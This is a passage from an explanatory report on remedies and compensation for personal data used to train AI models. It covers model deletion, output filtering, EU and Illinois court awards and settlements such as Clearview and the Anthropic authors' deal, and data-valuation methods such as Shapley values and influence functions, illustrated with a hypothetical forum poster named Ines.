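The most drastic alternative is to destroy the model. According to the legal review site Jotwell, the FTC first ordered this in 2019, when it told Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data it had collected. Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that courts would often find the remedy disproportionate, for example in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Lee notes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators and litigants first demanded deletion when a company had collected data unlawfully, but now also demand it when the harm comes from how someone uses the model. Lee concludes that deletion is often the wrong remedy.

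If the model in the invented case were destroyed, the company would lose a model that earns $500 million a year, and its users would lose it too. Retraining without the data would cost $200 million and do just as much for the people who want their data out. Destruction makes more sense for a specialised product like Everalbum's face-recognition technology.

At the other extreme, the company can leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Some people do not accept this as erasure. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the case of Alexander Hanff, about whom ChatGPT had given false information. He dismissed OpenAI's filter as inadequate and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and all training data containing his personal data.

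Cofone instead favours strengthening purpose limitation, the principle that a company may use data only for the purposes for which it collected it. Unlike a one-off sale, this continues to restrict the company after it has the data. It could, for instance, stop a company from using a model trained on patients' forums to screen job applicants. Purpose limitation is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything.

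The table compares how well each remedy answers Ines's two complaints.

| Remedy | If she fears that her employer will find out | If she objects to the use of her words |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without her post | Helps, unless other people's posts reveal it | Ends the use |
| Output suppression | Helps with ordinary questions on the company's own service | Doesn't help |
| Leaving her post out of the next model | Helps only once the company retires the current one | Ends the use, but later |
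| Limits on purpose | Helps if they rule out screening employees | Narrows the use |
| Payment | Compensates her afterwards | Gives her a share of the benefit, but the use continues |

Of these remedies, only money can make up for harm that has already happened. It is a poor way to prevent harm unless the amount is large enough to change what the company does. A company allowed to choose between running a filter and paying people would pick whichever was cheaper, which would often be payment if few people claimed. It would be better to require the filter and the exclusion from future training in every case, and to use payment only for the influence the data still has on the model.

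That influence lasts as long as the company keeps using the model, which is a reason to pay people every year. A single payment of $20 gives the company no reason to retire the model sooner. If the company instead paid each of the 10 million people $20 a year, it would spend the price of a retraining every year, so it would save money by retraining any model it expected to use for much longer than a year.

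## What have courts and settlements paid for misused personal data?

No law requires an AI company to make the yearly payments described above, so compensation for misused personal data has come from lawsuits. In Europe, a person can sue under Article 82 of the GDPR, and most awards have been a few hundred euros or less unless the person proved serious harm. In the United States, a few people can sue on behalf of everyone affected, and some companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle. No court appears to have awarded anyone damages for the use of their personal data to train an AI model, but some of these cases are similar enough to suggest what Ines might get.

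### What a claimant has to prove in Europe

Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to support. One man who hadn't consented was upset that it had linked him to a particular party and sued for €1,000, though the postal service hadn't shared the results about him with anyone else. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a press release on the case, a claimant has to show that a GDPR violation caused damage. But the damage doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, partly because different judges would set that minimum differently.

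The Court left the amount of compensation to national law, as long as it fully covers the damage. Its purpose is not to punish anyone. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), where a German bank employee mistakenly sent a job applicant's data to an outsider, the Court ruled that judges can't consider how much the company was at fault when setting the amount. The lawyers Allnutt and Becker (2026) add in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* that judges also can't reduce the amount because the person has won an order against repeating the violation. So Ines could get both compensation and an order, but a company that took her data deliberately would owe her no more than one that took it carelessly. Courts therefore can't use Article 82 to take away what a company gained by breaking the law.

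The Court of Justice of the European Union most recently stated these rules in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). A man had signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked thirteen days later to see the data the optician held on him, and demanded €1,000 when it refused. The Court held that people can claim compensation for a violation of their right of access even if the company didn't misuse any data. It applied the same reasoning to the right to erasure, because companies usually violate that right by refusing a request. If a company wrongly rejected Ines's erasure request, she could claim for the refusal without proving that the original training was unlawful.

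The Court also accepted that uncertainty about whether a company has processed someone's data can count as damage. This could matter a great deal for AI training, because Ines can't find out whether a model learned from her post. But she would have to prove that the uncertainty had actually affected her. If she relied on a fear of future misuse, a judge would have to find that fear well founded, and the evidence that models rarely reproduce a single forum post would count against her. People get nothing if they hand over data just to create a claim, for example by posting their medical history online in order to sue AI companies.

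### A hundred euros for loss of control

Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people entered random phone numbers into a Facebook tool for finding friends. When a number matched an account, they copied the user's details, and in April 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. One of them was a German man who had made his phone number visible only to himself but hadn't changed a separate setting, which by default let anyone with the number find his profile. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded him nothing, ruling that losing control of data isn't damage in itself.

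Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, reversed this in *VI ZR 10/24* (2024), holding that even a brief loss of control over personal data is damage, whether or not anyone misuses the data or the person worries about it. The judges had no objection to an award of about €100 in a case like this one and thought an award under €10 would probably be too low. They sent the case back to the court in Cologne, which still had to decide whether Facebook had broken the law. Paying all 533 million users €100 each would cost €53.3 billion, although the GDPR doesn't cover many of them and most people never sue.

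The man's lawyers had used standard text from many similar lawsuits, and the Cologne court had held this against him. The Bundesgerichtshof was less strict, since millions of people affected by the same leak will naturally describe similar consequences. This reasoning would also help people whose data was used to train the same AI model.

The judges said a court setting the amount should consider how sensitive the data is, what people normally use it for, how many people could receive it and how long the loss of control lasts. It should also consider whether the person can regain control, for example by changing their phone number. Some of these factors favour Ines, because information about epilepsy is more sensitive than a phone number, she can't change her medical history, and the company may use the model for years. But nobody is known to have extracted the information from the model.

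Where a person could regain control of their data with reasonable effort, the judges suggested using the cost of doing so as a guide to compensation. For the man in the Facebook case, that was the cost of changing his number. For Ines, it would be the cost of retraining the model. But the guide applies only when the effort is reasonable, so it gives no figure for data that nobody can practicably remove.

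Ines also published the forum post herself. Allnutt and Becker consider it an open question whether people can lose control of data they have already made public, and they think a claimant will arguably have to show that a third party accessed it. But the Bundesgerichtshof didn't treat publicity as a complete defence. The Cologne court had rejected the part of the claim about the man's name, gender and user ID because he had accepted terms that made them public, and the Bundesgerichtshof said it should have checked whether his consent was valid. Ines would have a better claim over her chat if the company had trained on it after she opted out, because she never made the chat public and the violation would be much clearer.

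In November 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a music streaming service's contractor had kept copies of users' data after its work ended, in breach of its contract. Someone later stole part of the data and offered it for sale on the dark web. The court confirmed that the user had suffered damage. An earlier hack of the same data could affect only the amount of compensation, because each new theft further reduced his control. The ruling is encouraging for people whose data a company fails to delete, but it involved an actual theft, and there has been none so far in Ines's case.

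### What proof of harm adds

Other awards since 2025 range from nothing to €50,000. In *Endurteil v. 27.06.2025*, Nuremberg's higher regional court (OLG Nürnberg) rejected a woman's claim over her leaked mobile number because the leak linked it only to the made-up name she used online. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay one person €400 for sending their data to the United States without a valid legal mechanism. The case was under appeal at the time.

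Leipzig's regional court made a much larger award in July 2025, ordering Meta to pay a Facebook user €5,000, according to the German law firm RA Plutte. The case concerned Meta's Business Tools, which other companies build into their websites and apps and which send Meta data about what people do there. A record of someone's browsing can reveal far more than a phone number, which may explain the difference. But this was a lower court, so its decision is weaker evidence of what German courts will award than the Bundesgerichtshof's €100.

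The €50,000 award went to a person whose data the EU's anti-fraud office had unlawfully disclosed. According to JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*, a professorship offer had been withdrawn with an explicit reference to the office's allegations, and there was medical evidence of harm to the person's health. Ines would need similar evidence, such as a letter from her hospital that mentioned what the chatbot had said about her epilepsy, and few employers would put that in writing. This award and the €400 one also came under separate rules for EU institutions, so courts applying Article 82 don't have to follow them.

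People who sue over AI training may lose before the court considers harm. In May 2025, Cologne's higher regional court refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts, because its preliminary view was that the training was lawful. If the training is lawful, Ines would get no compensation for it under Article 82.

### Fixed sums in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act largely avoids the problem of proving harm by setting damages in advance. The law restricts how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois.

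Facebook's settlement over face recognition in users' photos covered about 6.9 million people, so even the lower amount, $1,000 each, would have come to $6.9 billion. Facebook paid $650 million. About 1.6 million people claimed, and after lawyers' fees each was due at least $345. Payments were that high because most eligible people didn't claim. If all of them had, each would have got about $80.

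Smaller groups can get much closer to the full amount. *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement* (Levine, 2026) estimates that workers at an Illinois logistics company who clocked in with a hand or fingerprint scan will receive about $964 each if a judge approves the deal at a hearing in January 2027. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that a much larger class action, against Apple, can go ahead. The $32.5 billion equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, but judging by the Facebook case, any settlement would probably be far smaller.

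Before 2024, the total could be higher because each scan might count as a separate violation. A worker who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days could have claimed $1 million at the lower rate. The Illinois legislature then limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans with the same method. Federal judges have since applied the change to pending cases, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Any law that set a fixed sum for AI training would need a similar rule, since a company might use the same post to train several models.

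Members of a very large class action may get nothing from a settlement. In August 2026, a federal appeals court approved a $62 million settlement over Google's use of location data that pays lawyers and outside organisations but not the people Google tracked. The judges agreed that paying everyone directly would be "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*. Split among 100 million people, $62 million would be 62 cents each, less than the cost of posting a cheque.

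### Clearview: a settlement with a company that couldn't pay

Clearview AI runs a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to convert each face into a set of measurements. A user who uploads a stranger's photograph gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. According to the National Law Review, the database holds more than 60 billion face images. If Ines lived in Illinois, her public wedding photograph could well be in it.

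People began suing Clearview in January 2020, after the *New York Times* reported on the company, and the courts combined eleven cases in Illinois. Illinois residents had the strongest claims because of the state's biometric law. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied on less specific state laws, and everyone else had little more than a claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself.

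Clearview couldn't pay what the law might have required. If all of Illinois's roughly 13 million residents had been in its database, damages of $1,000 each would have come to $13 billion, and the company was worth about $225 million. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said Clearview couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The first round of negotiations failed for this reason. If the plaintiffs had won at trial, Clearview would probably have gone bankrupt, and they would have had to share whatever was left with its other creditors.

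The lawyers instead agreed that Clearview would owe the class the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official could also sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the final approval. Based on the company's estimated value in January 2024, the stake was worth about $51.75 million. The two sides chose 23% partly because a larger stake might have scared off the investors Clearview needed to survive, so the amount had little to do with the value of anyone's facial data.

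Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, residents of the three other states five each, and everyone else one. If all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States were in the database and filed claims, a share would be worth about 7 cents and an Illinois resident would get 71 cents, before legal fees. If only one person in a hundred filed a claim, these amounts would rise to about $7 and $71, but claimants might wait years for the money or never get it.

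The settlement didn't require Clearview to delete any faces or stop collecting new ones. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred it from giving private companies access to the database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and had given Illinois residents a way to opt out. Clearview later responded to new laws in some other states by extending the opt-out or ceasing to do business there. People elsewhere got no deletion and had no usable right to demand it. The settlement gave people money instead of deletion, although Clearview could delete a person's measurements from its database.

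None of the eight original class representatives accepted the Clearview deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. A district judge approved it in March 2025. The consumer group Public Citizen represented two members of the nationwide class in an appeal, arguing that the deal effectively made people endorse the activity they had called unlawful. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia supported them. The states wanted an order stopping Clearview from using class members' faces or, failing that, an opt-out for everyone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

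Their most interesting objection was that the settlement tied people's compensation to the growth of the business they were suing. They quoted a law review article that described such deals as "transforming victims into shareholders". A stake pays people more if Clearview sells more searches of their faces, whereas a yearly payment would push a company to retire its model.

The Seventh Circuit wasn't persuaded that this made the deal unfair. The judges thought that the nationwide claims were speculative, that a settlement doesn't have to stop the conduct people complain about, and that an uncertain stake was better than a share of a bankrupt company. They did call the idea of a market where uneasy class members could sell their shares "intriguing".

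But on 13 July 2026 the judges cancelled the approval because of how the class was to divide the money. Everyone who had agreed to the settlement on behalf of the class came from one of the four favoured states, and nobody had negotiated for the people who would get one share. The judges said a ratio of ten to one might be fair, but they could not tell without separate representatives for that group. They also told the district court, which had never examined Clearview's revenue, to look at the company's finances itself if the parties returned with a similar deal. The case is now back in the district court, and nobody is entitled to money under the old agreement. A separate lawsuit in California is due to go before a jury in March 2027.

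The ruling matters for any large payment to people whose data is in a model, because their legal claims will vary in strength. A company can settle with the whole group cheaply by giving most of the money to the people most likely to sue.

### Why authors got $3,000 a book

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees, shared between authors and publishers. This was a copyright case, but it shows how much more people can recover when the law and the facts favor them.

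| Settlement | Total | Who shares it | Amount each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, face recognition | $650 million | About 1.6 million claimants | At least $345 |
| Clearview, cancelled on appeal | About $52 million, if the stake could be sold | Everyone in the database | 7 to 71 cents if everyone in the country claimed |
| Google, location data | $62 million | Lawyers and outside organisations | Nothing for the people tracked |
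| Anthropic, books | $1.5 billion | Owners of about 480,000 books | About $3,000 per book |

American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 books, the maximum would have been $72 billion. Anthropic could also afford the $1.5 billion settlement, which equalled about two weeks of its spending on computing a year later. The lawyers could list the books and find their owners because the settlement covered only works with a copyright registration and a standard book number.

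Ines has none of these advantages. She automatically owns the copyright in her forum post, but she would have had to register it to claim the fixed sums in an American court, and hardly anyone registers a forum post. Her post may have appeared under a username, and no public register connects it to her.

The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. In the $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic therefore agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but it kept its trained models unchanged. The authors would have had a much weaker case if they had sued over the training itself, and Ines probably would too.

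### Lawsuits over training on messages and posts

Several people and companies have sued over AI training on private conversations or users' posts. In January 2025, a LinkedIn subscriber accused the company of sharing customers' private messages with others for AI training. He sought $1,000 per person under a federal law that protects stored communications, plus other damages. LinkedIn denied the accusation, and he dropped the case within days. Outsiders can rarely see what data a company has trained on, so they can easily sue over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

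In August 2025, Justin Brewer of California sued Otter.ai, which makes software that joins video calls and transcribes them. He alleged that the company had recorded a call he was on and used the recording to train its systems without his consent, although he had no account with it. He is seeking damages for everyone affected and an order to stop the practice. Wiretapping laws, some of which set fixed damages as the Illinois biometric law does, could make such claims valuable. But these laws protect private conversations and would not cover posts on an open forum.

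Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it took users' forum posts for training without a licence. Reddit wants damages and an order barring further use. It also complains that Anthropic, unlike the AI companies that pay Reddit for access, has no arrangement for respecting users' deletions. This is close to Ines's own complaint. But if Reddit wins, the damages will go to Reddit, and the people who wrote the posts will have no automatic claim to a share.

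## How much did one person's data contribute to a model?

If Reddit won its lawsuit and decided to share the damages with its users, it would have to work out how much each user should get. It could pay people according to how much their posts improved the model. Computer scientists call measuring this contribution data valuation. It can work for small models with a few large contributors, but for one person's posts in a large language model it gives tiny amounts that depend heavily on the method.

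### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest measure is leave-one-out. A company trains one model on everyone's data and another on everyone's data except Ines's, then gives both the same test. If N is the set of all contributors and V(S) is the score of a model trained on the data of group S, the value of person i is

v_i = V(N) − V(N without i).

A person's leave-one-out value, the drop in a model's score when their data is removed, tells a company what it would lose by deleting that data, but it undervalues people with similar data. Suppose three people contribute to a small medical model. Ines and Rui have written near-identical accounts of a first seizure, and Marta has written about medication. Either seizure account alone raises the model's score on an epilepsy test by 11 points, and the two together raise it by 12. Marta's post adds 8 points whatever else is in the data,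 so all three together add 20. Without Ines's account the gain would be 19, so her leave-one-out value is 1 point, and Rui's is the same. A company that paid on this basis would pay Ines and Rui for 2 points in total, although their accounts together add 12.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. It is the average number of points a contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

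| Order of joining | Ines adds | Rui adds | Marta adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Rui, Marta | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Ines, Marta, Rui | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Marta, Ines, Rui | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Rui, Ines, Marta | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Rui, Marta, Ines | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Marta, Rui, Ines | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **6** | **6** | **8** |
| **Leave-one-out value** | **1** | **1** | **8** |

Ines and Rui now split the 12 points between them, and the three values add up to 20. For n contributors, the formula is

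φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include person i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group joins before person i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. People who contribute equally get equal values, people who add nothing get zero, everyone's values add up to the total value of the data, and a person's value on several tests combined is the sum of their values on each test. These properties are attractive for a payment rule, and *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes using the Shapley value to divide money fairly among data sources.

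However, it rewards copying. If Rui posts his account again under another name, and the extra copy adds nothing to the score, the three identical accounts split the 12 points and get 4 each. Rui now has 8 points, and Ines has dropped from 6 to 4. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) describes the same problem in AI markets, where redundant data derived from someone's work can take compensation away from the person who made the original. Ines could lose most of her payment to websites that republished her post.

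The exact calculation also requires training a separate model for every possible group of people, or 2^n models for n people. Three people require eight models, including one trained on nobody's data, and thirty people require more than a billion. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* instead samples 64 random orders for adding people's data and uses a stand-in model that takes less computation. For 10 million people, 64 orders would still require training up to 640 million models.

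### Estimating contribution without retraining

Methods for language models therefore mostly start from the gradient, written ∇L, which lists how the model's error on a passage changes as each parameter changes. If the parameter changes that would help the model predict Ines's post would also help it with a test passage about epilepsy, her post probably contributed something. Influence functions measure this on the finished model:

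influence = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(post).

H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the error as the parameters change together. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so practical versions of the calculation approximate it. A negative result means that giving the post more weight would reduce the error on the test passage, so the post helped.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculate Shapley values while the model is training. Each step changes the parameters so little that the effects of the passages in a batch nearly add up, and when effects simply add up, each passage's Shapley value is just its own effect. Whenever the program processes Ines's post, it credits her with

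η ∇L(test) · ∇L(post),

where η is the step size, and it adds up her credits over the whole run. If it processes her post only once, a single step determines her entire value. A more precise version reduces her credit when the same batch contains similar passages. The simple version took hardly any longer than ordinary training, and the precise one took about twice as long.

Wang and colleagues tested a method for estimating how much each training passage contributed to a small GPT-2 model's predictions. They took training passages, had GPT-4 write about similar topics in different words, and checked how highly the method ranked the original passage as a contributor to predicting the new text. On average, the original ranked about 142nd out of roughly 320,000 passages, while a ranking based on shared words put it around 20,900th. They conclude that people deserve compensation even if a model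 never repeats their words. But about 16% of the passages had negative values, and the model trained faster without them, so under a strict contribution rule the people who wrote them would owe the company money.

The method also values data for one particular training run. *Rethinking Data Value* points out that identical data can make different contributions depending on what the model has already learned. If the shuffle put Rui's account before Ines's, he could get more credit for the same story. That credit would accurately reflect what happened in that run, but the order of the shuffle is a strange reason to pay him more.

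### How accurate are the estimates?

The direct way to check an estimate of a passage's contribution is to remove the passage, retrain the model, and measure how much its performance changes. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is prohibitively expensive for large language models and that even approximate versions take hundreds of retrainings. Researchers can still do the full check for very short training runs.

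In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three existing models a little further on 512 passages of 128 tokens each. They repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and compared the true effect of each omission on 64 test passages with several methods' estimates. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means a method put the passages in exactly the right order and 0 means its order was no better than random. The times are how long one chip took to estimate the effects on all 64 test passages.

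| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, on a sample of parameters | 0.76 in 28 seconds | 0.64 in 103 seconds | 0.63 in 170 seconds |
| EK-FAC, an approximate influence function | 0.66 in 17 seconds | 0.43 in 447 seconds | 0.40 in 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 seconds | 0.33 in 289 seconds | 0.37 in 368 seconds |

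The best result was 0.85, from a version of AdamW-influence that used all of GPT-2's parameters and took 19 minutes. It needed too much memory to run on the two larger models.

A correlation of 0.63 is useful to an engineer choosing training data, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to pay someone. It also measures only the order of the passages, and setting payments requires amounts. The training runs were tiny, at about 65,000 tokens each, and a run on 15 trillion tokens is about 230 million times longer.

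Longer training probably makes the estimates worse. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that errors in methods that follow the training run grow with the step size and with the amount of training after the model sees the passage. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when they used a step size 12 times as large. Most earlier methods also assumed a simpler update rule than AdamW, which developers generally use. Correcting this roughly doubled the correlation in several tests. Even the corrected method would probably do worst on data that a model learned early in training, which could include Ines's forum post.

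The cost of producing scores is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues used a simple method that compares gradients to score passages for a model with 110 billion parameters. Four Nvidia H200 chips scored about 7 passages of 512 tokens per second. At that speed, scoring 15 trillion tokens against a handful of test passages would take about 4.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $9 million, or 2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A company could afford this, but checking the scores would be too expensive for anyone.

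Different methods also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Some used gradients, some used the model's internal activity, and others used the similarity of meaning or wording between passages. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similar meaning. One method's scores consistently predicted which of two passages another method would rank higher more than 75% of the time only if both methods were of the same type, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

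Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best at every task, and simple alternatives sometimes did as well. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company that had to pay people according to their data's contribution would have a reason to do this. A law requiring such payments would have to name the method, because the choice would determine who got the money.

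### Values that change with data preparation

Even when the valuation method stays the same, routine decisions about preparing the data can change the values. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted between 1% and 30% of the entries in nine public datasets in table form, on subjects such as diabetes, credit and contraception. They then handled the gaps in 12 common ways, such as dropping incomplete rows, inserting the column's average, or having a program guess the missing entry from the others. They valued every record in each version using four methods, including leave-one-out and two estimates of the Shapley value.

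Each change in how missing entries were handled also changed the ranking of the records. In one comparison on the contraception data, the correlation between two rankings was 0.32, meaning that roughly a third of all pairs of records swapped places. Some records changed value sharply even though they had no missing entries.

The values also tended to be lower for unusual records. In a dataset where 91% of the records belonged to one category, both Shapley estimates gave lower values to records in the other category. In the contraception survey, records of women with many children often had low values. This is probably because models are tested mostly on common cases, so data about uncommon ones does little to raise the score. A person with a rare condition could therefore be paid less than someone with a common one, although a model is more likely to memorise rare data.

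Naggita and LaChance argue against using these values as prices. Sellers couldn't predict how a minor technical choice would affect their payment, while buyers could make such choices deliberately to pay less. Members of minorities might get less for their data. Sellers would also have to hand over their data before learning the price. Naggita and LaChance suggest it may be fairer to set prices in advance, without reference to any model. They recommend that anyone who does use data values publish a "DValCard", a short document explaining how they prepared the data and calculated the values.

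These were small tables and simple models. Developers of language models don't fill in missing table entries, but they do choose which pages to filter out, which duplicates to remove and which test to use, so the data values they calculate could be just as unstable. The company already has Ines's data, so the objection about handing over data first matters less for her. Manipulation is a bigger concern in her case because the company also controls the model, the test and the calculation, and a DValCard would only describe its choices.

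### Why one person's value approaches zero

Even if somebody solved all these problems and could measure contributions perfectly, Ines's would still be tiny. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (Covert, Ji and colleagues, 2024) measured how much one record improved simple models as the amount of other data grew. In a test on 100 to 1,000 film reviews, a record's average contribution was close to c/k^α, where k is the number of other records, and c and α vary from record to record. For most records, α was between 1 and 1.5. At 1.5, a dataset 100 times as large makes the record worth a thousandth as much.

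They didn't test language models, but the result follows from a pattern that language model developers rely on. A model's error falls predictably as the amount of data grows, roughly as ε + b/n^λ, where n is the number of records and ε is the error that no amount of data would remove. The table uses invented values, with ε = 1, b = 4 and λ = ½, and gives each person one record. The last column shows how much lower the error is than that of a model trained on one person's data.

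| People | Model's error | One person's leave-one-out value | All those values added up | Value of all the data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 3.96 |
| 10 million | 1.001 | 0.00000000006 | 0.0006 | 4.0 |

The data becomes slightly more valuable as a whole while each person's contribution almost disappears.

The company in the invented case above attributed $50 million of its annual profit to personal data. If it paid each person a share of that profit based on their leave-one-out value, it would pay out about $8,000 a year in total, or less than a tenth of a cent each. If it used Shapley values instead, it would pay out the full $50 million, an average of $5 each.

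One person's Shapley value also approaches zero as the number of contributors grows, though more slowly. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) proved that it shrinks roughly in proportion to log(I)/I, where I is the number of contributors. Going from 1,000 contributors to 10 million therefore cuts it by a factor of about 4,300. The value also depends on how much data the person has and how far it differs from everyone else's in ways that affect performance, so a person with typical data has an even lower value. The proof assumes that performance depends on the mix of data and not on the amount. That isn't true of language models, so the result shows the general pattern but can't be used to calculate anyone's payment.

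Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, point out that if payments followed these values, people with near-zero contributions would get nothing, even though someone had to collect and assess their data. Adding up scores for individual documents doesn't solve the problem, because the total can differ from the documents' combined effect. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe an experiment in which researchers scored documents by how much each contributed to a model's toxicity. Removing the highest-scoring 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

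The Shapley value can divide the $50 million, but the size of that sum depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the model would be worthless if either the personal data or the company were missing. If these are the only two contributors, each gets half of the profit. If the company's chips and its engineers count separately, and both are essential, the data gets a third. The formula doesn't determine who should count, so the data's share would depend on negotiation or a law.

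If Ines's post adds nothing measurable to a model, the company also has a weaker case for keeping it, because leaving it out of the next model would make no measurable difference. Matlin and colleagues add that data which helped one model may not help a later one, so even a high contribution wouldn't necessarily justify using the data again.

### What it would cost to replace the data

Another approach is to estimate what the company would have had to pay for the text, without examining the model. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write, from scratch, as much text as was used to train each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

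The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, research or edit, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. At that rate, a 2,000-word blog post would cost $4, a 70,000-word novel $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* $85,560, although its publisher spent about $32 million on the 15th edition before printing.

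Even so, the text would have cost at least 10 times as much as training the model in every case, and for most models between 10 and 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Eight of the ten companies studied would have had to spend more than 10% of their annual revenue on the text for one model, and three of them more than their entire annual revenue. Because few companies could pay this in advance, Kandpal and Raffel suggest alternatives such as royalties from the model's revenue.

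At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would cost roughly $24 billion. That is about 50 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, but only about seven months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its 2026 rate. The largest companies could probably afford much more now than when Kandpal and Raffel wrote. Smaller ones couldn't, and Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge the objection that compulsory payment might strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

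Some argue that a model learns from text as people do, and a programmer who gets a promotion after reading a helpful blog post doesn't owe the blogger anything. But the programmer is one reader, whereas an AI company copies trillions of words to build a commercial product that may compete with the people who wrote them. The comparison works better for a single post than for the whole collection, as does the leave-one-out value.

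A more serious problem is that replacement cost measures what the text would cost to write, which may be more than anyone would pay. If companies had to hire writers, they would train on far less text and choose it more carefully. Most people also wrote their posts for reasons other than training AI. Ines wanted advice from other patients, and would have written her post even if AI didn't exist. When publishers and platforms license their text, the prices they negotiate depend on bargaining power as well as the work that went into the writing.

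The method has one large advantage over data valuation because anyone can count words, so Ines wouldn't have to trust the company's choice of test or valuation method. Her 100-token post is about 75 words, which would take two and a half minutes to type, so she would get 16 cents.

### Usefulness and sensitivity

Sixteen cents might be a reasonable price for the typing, but Ines objects that the company has used information about her health. Replacement cost does not reflect this. A paid writer who had never had a seizure could invent a similar account, and the model would probably learn just as much from it. The parts of the post that could harm Ines, her name and the fact that the story is true, are worth almost nothing to the company.

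Contribution also doesn't measure how sensitive data is, as the rose-pruning example showed. Ines's phone number would help a model predict almost nothing except the number itself, so its measured contribution would be close to zero. Its main effect may be that the model memorises it, which is bad for Ines and useless to the company.

Sensitive data is sometimes useful. If a company building a medical chatbot tested it on questions about epilepsy, Ines's post would score higher than in a test on cooking or law. The score would rise because of the post's subject, not because of the risk to her. The same post written anonymously would have contributed as much and put her at much less risk.

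Ines's own valuation of her data could take that risk into account, if she knew how large it was.

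## Can people judge what their data is worth?

Suppose the company offers Ines $20 to leave her forum post in its model. To judge whether that is fair, she would need to know whether the company trained on the post, which models learned from it, what someone could infer about her from them, what harm might follow years later, and how much the company earns from data like hers. She can find out very little of this. Experiments show that the price people put on their data depends heavily on how they are asked, so her reply may not show how much she values keeping the post out of the model.

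### What Ines can find out today

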